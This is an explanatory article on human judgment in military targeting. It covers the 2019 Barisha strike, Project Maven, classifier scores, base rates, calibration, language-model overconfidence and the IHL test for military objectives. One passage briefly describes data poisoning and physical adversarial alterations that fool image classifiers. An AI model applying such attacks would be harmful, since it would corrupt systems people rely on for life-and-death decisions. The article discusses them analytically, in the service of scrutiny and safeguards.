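# Human judgment in military targeting beyond pattern detection

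## What decisions does an attack require beyond finding a target?

In military targeting, armed forces choose people and objects to attack, decide how to attack them and assess the results. Since 2017 the United States has used computer vision (software that finds and labels things in images) for part of this work, and other armed forces have adopted similar tools. This software can detect a vehicle or a person in an image, but people still have to judge whether an attack would be lawful, estimate how many civilians it might harm and decide whether to order it.

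A US strike in Syria on October 26, 2019, illustrates the difference between finding a target and the later steps in an attack. Special operations forces were raiding a compound near the village of Barisha where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State group (ISIS), was hiding. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. The Pentagon was also using Project Maven, its program for applying AI to surveillance footage. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat says that all three were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press.

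There is little public evidence of Maven's part in this. Shabibi takes the claim from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The US public radio network NPR sued for the military's file on the strike, and its account of that file, *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), does not mention the software. The timeline is better documented. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had fought combatants moments before. It turned toward the compound, with ground troops some 344 meters ahead, and drove 165 meters before anyone tried to ward it off. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 meters in front of it, and the strike followed. The road was unlit, and NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour the driver had two or three seconds to react.

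US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, cleared its troops and classified the men as combatants, NPR (2020) reported. It later opened a second review to reach a "final determination" of their status, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). Shabibi writes that the military never released the results, so the public still has no settled answer about who the men were.

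Nobody disputes that there was a van. Whether attacking it was permissible depended on who was inside, what they were doing, what else the fire would hit and how the law applied to those facts. A flawless vehicle detector would have produced the same output for a van full of gunmen and a van full of olive pickers.

### The law that the later decisions apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It covers every weapon and method of fighting, including software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes this law, names three IHL principles in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI: distinction, proportionality and precautions.

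Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives, combatants and other people who may lawfully be targeted, including civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

The proportionality rule bans an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule matters when the target is lawful. A strike on an enemy truck, for example, can still be illegal because of the harm expected to a family in the house beside it. Because the rule compares expected harm with expected advantage, the actual outcome does not by itself settle whether the attack was lawful.

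Precautions in attack are the duties to verify targets, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. They apply to both the people who plan an attack and those who carry it out, until the weapon lands. Both groups must take the precautions that are feasible, so what the law requires depends partly on the time and information available.

### Ten decisions, in order

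Applying these rules takes roughly ten decisions: detecting, classifying and identifying a possible target, deciding its legal status, judging certainty, estimating harm, weighing proportionality, choosing means, approving the attack, and reassessing.

A detection is a report that something of interest is present at a place in the data. More than half of Maven's detections in its early use in Somalia were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book (Kraus, 2026). Classification labels the thing detected, for example as a "vehicle" or "person", and is called machine classification when software does it. Identification then establishes that the person or object at that place is the intended one. For a known militant's car, this means matching the car to the militant. The men at Barisha were apparently strangers, so there was no known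 person to match them to. Gen. Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, described them days later as militants unaffiliated with ISIS who had headed to the scene.

The next decision is legal classification, which is whether a person, object or class of them may lawfully be attacked. US forces based their classification of the van on its behavior. McKenzie said that it "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed." Its approach shows hostile intent only if the driver noticed the warnings, understood them and had time to obey. The military says troops had also fired two earlier volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat says he and his friends saw no such warning.

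Many forces also check a proposed target against a no-strike list, but this check alone does not establish whether an attack would be lawful. One ally comments in NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016) that an entity may be listed for policy reasons, so attacking it does not always break the law. An unlisted object is not necessarily a lawful target either, because no list includes every civilian object, such as each civilian van in Idlib province.

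A commander must also decide how much certainty an attack requires and whether there is time to get it. NPR found no evidence in the file that the men were combatants beyond the split-second assessment troops made in the dark. Some early information was also wrong. In 2019 a US defense official relayed initial reports that the van had fired on the helicopters, but in a 2020 email obtained by NPR, an official said that it had not. An analyst who worked on the military's 2020 assessment recommended a short top-secret annex with whatever intelligence supported calling the men "unlawful enemy belligerents," but Central Command told NPR in 2023 that it had no record of one.

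Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, who has advised the US government on civilian casualties, calls the episode a misidentification. That can mean that troops fired at the wrong van, or that they fired at the van they intended but were wrong about the people in it. If Barakat is telling the truth, the troops at Barisha made the second mistake, and tracking the vehicle more carefully would not have prevented it.

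The next three decisions depend on one another. Staff estimate the harm to civilians, the commander weighs it against the expected advantage, and somebody chooses the weapon, the aim point and the moment. The estimate depends on the weapon and the moment, so if it is too high, staff look for a smaller bomb or an emptier street and estimate again. All three decisions also depend on the earlier legal classification. Once the commander has classified three men as combatants, they no longer count as civilians at risk, and a strike on a dark road appears to cause almost no civilian harm. If he had known they were civilians, the principle of distinction would have prohibited the attack, whatever the expected advantage.

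An attack is approved when a person with the authority to order it does so. Reassessment continues after approval because the facts keep changing. At Barisha, a pilot took secondary explosions as a sign that the van carried weapons, but the 2020 assessors could not establish what had exploded. The men got out and ran, and US forces fired at them again. That second burst required its own decision, because the men were fleeing a wrecked van and were no longer driving toward any troops.

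### The targeting cycle, and the version for people in a hurry

Armed forces organize this work as a cycle. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, divides the joint targeting cycle, which several services share, into six phases: the end state and commander's objectives; target development and prioritization; capabilities analysis; the commander's decision and force assignment; mission planning and force execution; and assessment. For targets that turn up at short notice, US forces use a quicker sequence, which the Army's manual *ATP 3-60* gives as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The ten decisions correspond roughly to the steps in both, as follows.

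| Decision | Phase of the joint targeting cycle | Step in the quicker sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Detect, classify | 2, target development | Find |
| Identify | 2, with a further check in 5 | Fix |
| Decide legal status, judge certainty | 2, with a further check in 5 | Fix and target |
| Estimate harm, choose means | 3, capabilities analysis | Target |
| Weigh proportionality, approve | 4, commander's decision | Target |
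| Reassess | 5 and 6, execution and assessment | Track, engage and assess |

Phase 1 has no row in the table because it comes before any particular target, but the military advantage that a commander weighs in phase 4 depends on objectives that somebody set in phase 1. The "Track" step involves little deciding, but earlier decisions depend on it. If the drone loses the car behind a building, somebody has to identify the car again. In real operations, the phases can also run backward or at the same time, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

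Deliberate targeting deals with planned targets, and dynamic targeting with targets of opportunity. An older edition of *JP 3-60*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, divides each group in two. Planned targets are either scheduled (to be attacked at a set time) or on call (ready for attack when the need arises). Targets of opportunity are either unplanned (the force knew about them but had not prepared an attack) or unanticipated (the force did not expect them). The van at Barisha appears to have been an unanticipated target.

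In practice, deliberate and dynamic targeting differ mostly in how much time is available. A staff working on a deliberate target can ask for another drone pass, or wait for the night shift to leave a factory. In dynamic targeting, the same legal duties apply and the same questions need answers, but some of the checks that would answer them are no longer feasible. Italy's reservation to the NATO doctrine puts positive identification of dynamic targets in the "fix" step, so the people running the operation make the identification with the target already in view. At Barisha, by the military's timing, less than two minutes passed between the sighting at the junction and the warning shots.

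Assessment after an attack can fail as well. Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, told NPR that the 2020 review concentrated on whether troops had acted reasonably on what they knew, and did not properly examine whether they had killed civilians by mistake. A force that checks only whether its commanders acted reasonably will not learn how often reasonable commanders are wrong. The reviewers also treated the photographs of the van as weaker evidence because they lacked metadata, the embedded record of when and where someone took a picture. An Airwars staff member objected in Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* that most social media platforms strip this data automatically. The US military had not raised the matter in any of the 93 earlier requests for information, from 2016 and 2017, that Airwars reviewed.

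### Who does what

Targeting cells typically have four jobs, though titles vary from force to force. The intelligence analyst studies footage, intercepts and reports, and tells the others what seems to be there and how good the evidence is. The targeteer, a specialist in target development, assembles the file on the target, works out which weapon and aim point would have the desired effect, and often prepares the harm estimate. The legal adviser tells the commander whether the attack would comply with IHL and with the rules of engagement, the force's own orders about when it may fire. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, decides whether to strike, and can decline even if the legal adviser says the attack would be lawful.

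When a headquarters has time, these people meet in working groups and boards, but in a raid the ground commander and an aircrew may do most of the work by radio. A machine's detection usually enters the chain at the analyst's end and can lose important details on the way up. If it reaches the commander as "vehicle approaching from the north," he can't tell from those words whether a person or a program first detected the vehicle, or whether anyone has checked the detection since.

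### Decision support and autonomous weapons

According to Shabibi, Maven served at Barisha as an AI decision support system (AI-DSS), software that uses AI to inform or recommend a decision that a person then makes. Blanchard and Bruun divide the functions of such systems into describing (flagging a vehicle in a video feed), predicting (forecasting where enemy troops will move) and recommending (nominating a target or a course of action). An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once it is activated. It need not involve AI, and some classifications include landmines.

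People decide in advance what type of target an autonomous weapon may attack, in what area and for how long, and the weapon applies those settings to whatever it meets. An AI-DSS leaves the decision about each particular attack to its user. If an autonomous weapon mislabels a non-target as a target (a false positive), the error leads straight to an attack unless something intervenes. A false positive from an AI-DSS causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so the safeguard that matters is the user's ability to challenge or disregard the output. The ICRC holds that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

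The line between the two is less clear in practice. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air defense missile, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages the selected target by itself, so the same hardware can fall on either side of the line depending on a setting. An AI-DSS can also influence a decision long before anyone makes it, because the way it ranks targets affects which ones its user looks at. If Shabibi's account is right, Maven influenced the decision at Barisha in this way by drawing the commander's attention to a van that nobody had been watching.

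*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues, from a case study of Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023, that they now help identify, select and nominate targets, and can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Calling a system "decision support" establishes that a person gives the order, but not how many of the ten decisions that person made. Kraus relays an account from Manson's book in which an officer uses the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

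## What does a machine classification tell its user?

When Maven's computer vision finds a possible target in drone or satellite video, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A detection usually consists of a position, a label and a confidence score, a number the model attaches to its output. The same user can check the label or order a strike in Maven Smart System, the program's main software platform, which displays the box. How far the user should trust the position, label and score depends on how the software produced them.

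### From pixels to a box, a label and a score

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel in each color. A detector is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable settings called weights, that converts those numbers into boxes and scores. To train it, people first draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and give each box a label, such as "truck." A training program then runs the network on the images, measures how much its output differs from the human boxes and labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

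A trained network handles a new image in roughly four steps:

1. Its early layers pick out simple patterns such as edges, and its later layers combine them into larger shapes such as a wheel or a gun barrel.
2. At many points across the image, it computes a score for each kind of object and the distances from that point to the four sides of a box.
3. Software discards the boxes with low scores and merges those that overlap.
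4. In some systems a second network, a classifier, takes the picture inside each box and gives it a score for each of several finer classes.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives a worked example of the two-network design. The imagined user is an officer at a submarine's periscope. The detector finds vessels, and the classifier sorts them among the 20 best-represented classes in a database of the world's warships. The team deliberately chose a photograph of a whaling ship and ran the classifier on it. The two highest scores were 28% for "training ship," which the team considers a rather civilian class, and 20% for "patrol boat," a military one.

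Classifiers like this usually end with a formula called softmax, which turns a raw score z for each class into a share of 100%:

share for class k = e^(z for class k) ÷ the sum of e^z over all classes

The shares always add up to 100%, even when none of the 20 classes is right. The classes apparently did not include whaling ships, so every available answer was wrong. The team then covered random parts of the photograph to see which parts changed the scores, and found that the harpoon on the bow had raised the military score. In the scenario, the officer zooms in, recognizes a whaling harpoon, and takes the submarine deeper to avoid a collision.

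The label "patrol boat" means that a picture resembles the training examples people labeled "patrol boat" more than it resembles those under other labels. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point compares this training to how small children learn to recognize cars. It adds that algorithms can identify objects at a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately, and that they help if "definable signatures exist." Hostile intent, which US forces relied on at Barisha, has no fixed visual signature, unlike a tank.

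A classifier's labels can be no better than the labels it was trained on. Maven's first labelers were volunteers from the military services, and their work was inconsistent. Some got so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the images, Katrina Manson told The Wire China in a 2026 interview about her book on the project. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone. The labels also have to be specific enough for the task. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, notes in *Sensing the Threat* that an analyst can often manage with "tank" or "truck," while targeting may require telling a Russian T-72 tank from a T-90. Pierson adds that negative examples (pictures of things that are not the target) often matter as much as positive ones.

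Wide-area cameras, which film several square kilometers from the air, give a classifier less detail. Each object covers so few pixels that software detects it by its motion and estimates its class mostly from its size, as HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB explain. In their second scenario, about guarding a military camp, the software labels some approaching figures as moving people with high confidence. It gives similar scores to "playing" and "running" as descriptions of their behavior, and a slightly lower score to "digging." An officer turns a close-up camera on the figures and sees that they are children playing.

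### From records to a rating

A system that scores people starts with records such as call logs, phone locations and the membership lists of chat groups. (Lavender, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, is one such system.) Engineers first decide which facts in the records to use, such as how often someone calls a known fighter. They then assemble a set of people labeled as members of an armed group and another labeled as non-members, and a training program calculates how much weight to give each fact.

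In one simple version, called logistic regression, the program adds up the weights that apply to a person and converts the total x into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). Suppose everyone starts at −3, frequent calls to a known fighter add 1.5, changing phones often adds 1, and regular visits to a watched building add 0.8. Someone with all three has a total of 0.3 and a rating of 0.57, whether that person is a courier for the group or a fighter's brother who repairs phones next door to the building.

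Nobody can see membership of an armed group in a call log the way an image labeler can usually see a truck in a picture. Engineers therefore train the model on a proxy label, a recorded fact that stands in for the one they want to know. For example, they might use "appears on an earlier list of suspects" in place of "is a fighter." The model then learns to find people who resemble those on the list. If the analysts who compiled the list tended to include relatives and neighbors of fighters, the model will tend to give relatives and neighbors high ratings too. A test against the same list won't reveal the problem, because it counts those ratings as correct. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the law of war and the development of targeting AI, examines proxy data as both a legal and a technical issue.

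A model also tends to repeat such errors because it applies the same weights to everybody. If those weights give one harmless phone repairer a high rating, they will probably do the same for others with the same habits. Similarly, an image detector that mistakes one kind of farm truck for a rocket launcher can repeat the mistake on every farm in the province. Different analysts make different mistakes, and one may catch what another has missed. A hundred flags from one model are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgments would be.

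### The threshold and the base rate

The system flags an object only when its score passes a threshold, which a person has to choose. With a low threshold, the system misses few targets but flags many harmless objects (false positives). Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, which are targets the system fails to flag. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but for any given model, moving the threshold reduces one kind and increases the other.

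Suppose a system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are hostile. At its usual threshold, it flags 90 of the hostile vehicles (90%) and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 (5%), so only 15% of its flags are right. The table adds a stricter and a looser setting, with invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Hostile vehicles flagged | Hostile vehicles missed | Harmless vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
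|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% |
| Usual: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Loose: catches 98%, wrongly flags 15% | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 6% |

The best row depends on whether analysts can check the flags. An analyst who spends two minutes on each would need 19.5 hours to check the 585 flags in the middle row. The loose setting might suit a search for missile launchers aimed at a city if there were enough analysts, but it would be reckless if nobody had time to check the flags. An engineer's choice of cutoff, such as 0.8, also does not determine how certain a commander must legally be before attacking.

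Few people would guess that a system with such good error rates is wrong about 85% of its flags. The cause is the base rate, the share of true targets among everything the system examines. Harmless vehicles outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1 here, so a small percentage of them is still a large number. If 2,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are hostile, the same system at the same threshold produces 1,800 true flags and 400 false ones, and 82% of its flags are right. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of true targets that the system catches and f the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags, then

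share of flags that are right = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

With 100 hostile vehicles, b is 0.01, and the formula gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15.

The same example shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. With 100 hostile vehicles, the system classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, yet a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. With 2,000 hostile vehicles, the system's overall accuracy falls slightly, to 94%, although each flag is far more likely to be correct.

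Commanders seldom know the base rate, and their own operations change it. Suppose a force finds and destroys 80 of the 100 hostile vehicles and then runs the system again. It catches 18 of the remaining 20 and still wrongly flags 495 harmless vehicles, so fewer than 4% of the flags are right. The detector hasn't changed, but an officer who learned to trust it in the first week would trust it too much in the third.

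A second check can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose a different sensor with the same error rates is used to check the 585 flagged vehicles. It would confirm 81 of the 90 hostile ones and only about 25 of the 495 harmless ones, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining flags would be right. If the second system was trained on the same images as the first, it would probably repeat many of the same mistakes, and the improvement would be much smaller.

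### When does 80% mean 80%?

A confidence score is a probability of being right only if the model is calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the objects that a calibrated model labels "tank" with a score of 80%, about 80% are tanks. To check this, testers run the model on images it has not seen before, group the results by score and count how many in each group are correct. They can summarize the gaps in one number, the expected calibration error:

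expected calibration error = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of the results) × |its average confidence − its accuracy|

Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives a score of 60% is perfectly calibrated, so its user at least knows to expect about four wrong labels in ten. A more accurate model, right 75% of the time but with scores of 99%, might do more damage, because users who see those scores would be more likely to skip necessary checks. Engineers can often fix overconfidence by rescaling the scores after a test, but the correction works only in conditions like those of the test.

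The base rate is one of those conditions. Suppose testers calibrate a model on vehicles of which half are hostile. A score of 80% then means the odds are four to one that a vehicle is hostile. The odds started at one to one, so the evidence in the picture multiplied them by four. In a district where one vehicle in a hundred is hostile, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them only to 4 to 99. The screen may still display 80%, but the chance that the vehicle is hostile is about 4%, even if every vehicle looks exactly as it did in the test.

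Few armed forces have written down what their staff should do with confidence scores. Pierson describes the doctrine for handling these scores and uncertainty as limited, and says that organizations lack clear rules for how machine error affects analytic products. Without such rules, staff can tell the commander that an object is a tank without mentioning that the classification had a confidence score of 62%.

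### New terrain, new season, new enemy

Scores are least reliable when the scene differs from the training data, which engineers call distribution shift. Softmax makes this problem worse because it only compares the known classes with one another. For example, a classifier with two classes, "tank" and "truck," might be given an image of a tractor under snow. If the tractor's outline produces a raw score of 8 for tank and 2 for truck, softmax converts these into 99.8% for tank. The high figure means that, by the model's measure, the image is much more like a tank than a truck, though it may not be much like either.

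HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB hope that an unfamiliar object will produce low scores across several classes, as the whaling ship did, so that the software can warn its user. That worked on one hand-picked photograph, but a system can also give high confidence scores when it is wrong. In real conditions in 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence, according to Military Times, which repeats what Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson told the news site Defense One. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

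Maven has had the same trouble. Its first algorithms learned mostly from drone video of the Middle East. When US forces tried them in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30% or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognize tanks, including those whose turrets had been blown off, and missed objects in the snow. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the Maven team collected satellite images of Russian armor on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain the algorithms. Retraining took time, and a force has the least time in the opening days of a war, when it probably also has the fewest pictures of the enemy's equipment in the places where it will fight.

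The sensor can change too. Some newer ship-recognition algorithms use video from a single camera on a vessel, and one drop of ocean spray can interrupt the tracking. The enemy also has reason to make recognition harder. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. A 2026 policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes two ways an opponent can attack the model itself. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the training images so that the model learns wrong labels. The other method alters the object being classified. For example, researchers have made an image-recognition system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting pieces of tape on it.

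ARI's claim that neither the operator nor the system can flag such wrong outputs in real time seems too strong. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System, reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. They did this within a program of exercises, with engineers at hand and a new development cycle every 90 days. Noticing that a system has performed badly over a week is also easier than knowing which of today's detections is wrong. Still, the case suggests that people who use a model regularly and can compare its output with what is on the ground will catch some failures that its scores don't reveal.

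### Maven's published accuracy figures

According to the best-known figures, Maven was about 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times gave these numbers in March 2026, during the US war with Iran, but they come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. They describe the software of two years earlier and are not a test of what US forces used in Iran.

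The word "accuracy" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the share of Maven's labels that were correct or the share of real objects that it found. Military Times does not specify which, and gives no false positive rate. Without that rate and the base rate, nobody can work out from the 60% figure how many of the boxes on a user's screen are correct. The early finding from Somalia, that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, does measure the share of boxes that were wrong. That share may reflect conditions in Somalia as much as the quality of the software, because even a fairly good detector will produce mostly false positives where targets are rare. Kraus recounts that in the same period, during a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A system that is wrong most of the time can still help analysts by finding things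 they miss, but it would be dangerous to use its detections as a target list.

Comparing algorithms with human analysts requires the same care. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Team members also argued that the comparison was unfair, since algorithms could search far more territory than analysts and leave people to check the results. Given the 84% figure, somebody probably did eventually measure human analysts on at least one task. But that accuracy rate doesn't account for the thousands of images an analyst never opens.

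Newer publications are more optimistic and contain fewer numbers. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists better accuracy, "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance," among the ways Maven has helped commands, but gives no test results. CSIS writes that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. That assessment, from Probasco's study, measured productivity and found that about 20 people matched the output of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Pierson goes furthest, calling the technology mature and saying that institutions and habits are the main obstacles to its use. She too gives no error rates, and her paper says that models trained on static data risk becoming obsolete quickly.

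Manson reports that by 2026 the military could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognized a Chinese destroyer, after an effort that began in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels. But she also learned that the accuracy of ship detection was still "not where anyone would want it to be." NGA has begun to accredit imagery models against formal criteria, with a standard "model card" for each, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that NGA had accredited two, one of them from Maven. If a card gave error rates by terrain, season and sensor, its readers could answer most of the questions that the 60% figure leaves open, but the public has not seen such rates for Maven.

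### When the output is a paragraph

Since late 2024, Maven's users have also had access to large language models. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude has supplied the language-model functions. Sean Batir, NGA's former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, identify patterns over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. According to Military Times, Claude also ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

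A classifier scores a fixed list of classes, so testers can count how often it assigns each class correctly. A language model composes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, then selects one. The model may produce "probably a command post" because analysts' reports often contain such phrases, with no measurement supporting the "probably." If a user asks for a percentage, the model generates that as text too.

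A written assessment also combines several claims. "Three launchers have moved to the depot, probably to prepare an attack" contains a count, an identification, a location and a guess about intentions. If the text rests on three separate detections, each with an 80% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The guess about intentions adds uncertainty that no detector score measures, yet in fluent prose it can sound as certain as the other claims.

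Researchers can still test whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and the published results are not reassuring. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti, Han and colleagues asked leading models very hard academic questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The models got most of the questions wrong and usually expressed high confidence anyway. Newer models have since replaced them, and the team selected questions that leading models had failed, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would on ordinary material. The results are still relevant because analysts also tend to want help with hard cases.

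*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Most common tests give no credit for "I don't know," so developers who train their models to do well on them reward guessing. The paper also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a 2023 model. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after the first stage of training, but noticeably less closely after the later stage that made it a better assistant. Neither paper tested intelligence reports, where the right answer may stay unknown for months or forever, which makes calibration much harder to measure.

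A military staff could build its own record of a model's accuracy by logging the model's percentages and comparing them with what turned out to be true. But the record would apply only to that model, and models change. In 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and when CSIS published its explainer, it was unclear which company's model would replace Claude in Maven. An "80% likely" from the new model may be right more or less often than the same figure from Claude, so the staff would need to build a new record.

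## When is a detected object or person a lawful target?

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines which objects an attacker may target. The rules for people come from several treaties and from customary law, and the United States and the ICRC disagree about part of them.

### The test for objects

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing all or part of it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

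A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for a UN war crimes prosecutor treated this definition as generally accepted, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives*. The United States has not joined the treaty. But the International Law Association's *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), by a study group of international lawyers, concludes that the same definition is customary law and gives states outside the treaty no extra latitude.

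Some scholars argue that destroying anything that contributes to military action brings a military advantage almost automatically. The study group rejected this, although some members would accept it for weapons and other things that are military by nature. Internet cables may be a counterexample. They contribute to military action because armed forces send data through them, but if an attacker cuts one, the network usually reroutes the data and the enemy loses nothing.

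The advantage also has to be military, so a better position in peace talks does not count. "Definite" rules out purely hypothetical advantages. The treaty's drafters rejected seven other adjectives, including "direct," "clear" and "substantial," and their rapporteur admitted that he was not very clear about why they chose this wording.

Of the four routes (nature, location, purpose and use), images help most with nature, which means an object's intrinsic character. A missile launcher contributes to military action because of what it is, and a warplane remains a military objective even in a hangar. A weapon's shape usually reveals what it is for, but images can still mislead. In the study group's example, a deserted barracks now houses refugees. It may look the same from the air as it did when soldiers lived there, but it is no longer a military objective unless its location or intended use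 makes it one.

Location covers places that one side needs to seize or keep from the enemy, such as a mountain pass. A satellite image shows where the pass is, but the pass's military importance depends on where each side means to go next. Staff have to learn this from their own plans and from intelligence about the enemy's.

Use means an object's current function. Images can be good evidence of use, such as when they show soldiers carrying crates into a school, but that evidence goes out of date. A civilian object can become a military objective when armed forces start using it, and it becomes civilian again when they stop. If the soldiers left the school yesterday, an image from the day before no longer justifies an attack.

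Purpose means intended future use, which an image cannot show directly. According to the International Law Association group, a commander needs clear indications that the enemy will use a particular object for military action, such as a decision the enemy has made but not yet carried out. The evidence need not be proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a worst-case scenario is not enough.

The group discusses a British order from the 1982 Falklands war that allowed the government to requisition merchant ships. If the order referred only to merchant ships in general, it did not make all of them military objectives. Argentina would have needed to know which ships the government was going to take, and it could not have learned this from software that recognized every British merchant ship at sea.

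### A tank, a bridge, an apartment block and a power station

A working enemy tank is one of the clearest cases of a lawful target. It qualifies by its nature, and destroying it weakens the enemy's forces. If the label "tank" is right, the detector has supplied most of what a commander needs to know about the object's status. Some doubt remains because a burned-out hulk, a museum piece and a tank captured by friendly troops may all resemble the training images.

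Bridges are harder because they are not military by nature. An earlier manual on air and missile warfare proposed that bridges, factories and railways could become military objectives by nature in some circumstances. The study group unanimously found no legal basis for this and classified such cases as military objectives by use. A drone that watches a bridge for two days may record military trucks crossing it. To judge the advantage of destroying the bridge, staff also need to know whether more trucks are coming and whether there is another crossing nearby. The bridge might become a civilian object again once the army has moved on, but a detector would still give it the same label.

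Most of the study group thought that an enemy command post on one floor of an apartment block makes the whole building a military objective. A minority argued that if an attacker can identify and hit only that floor, the rest of the building stays civilian. The majority replied that the definition should not depend on technology, because the forces with the best weapons would then be under stricter rules than their enemies. The disagreement matters less than it might seem to, because the residents keep their protection either way, and most of the group would also count damage to their apartments as civilian harm when judging proportionality.

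The same reasoning does not extend to the building next door. Each building in a school compound is a separate object, and only those that meet the test are military objectives. A detector learns where to draw boxes from examples labeled by people, so it may put one box around an entire compound. Somebody then has to separate the objects inside the box before deciding which may be attacked.

A power station that supplies both an army camp and a hospital is a dual-use object, meaning that it serves both military and civilian purposes. IHL has no separate category for such objects. Once the station's military use meets the test, the whole station is a military objective, even if the camp takes a small share of the electricity. The study group favors the view that the loss of the station's civilian function still counts as incidental harm, but acknowledges that some lawyers disagree. A thermal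 image can show that the station is running, but staff need information about the grid to learn where the power goes. They also need to know whether the camp has generators, because if it does, an attack might cut power to the hospital but not to the camp.

In 2005 a claims commission ruled that Eritrea's Hirgigo power plant, which Ethiopia had attacked, was a military objective by purpose because Eritrea intended it to supply a major port and naval facility. The commission added that few military advantages are more evident than effective pressure to end a war. The study group rejected this second argument because it would allow attacks for purely political gain.

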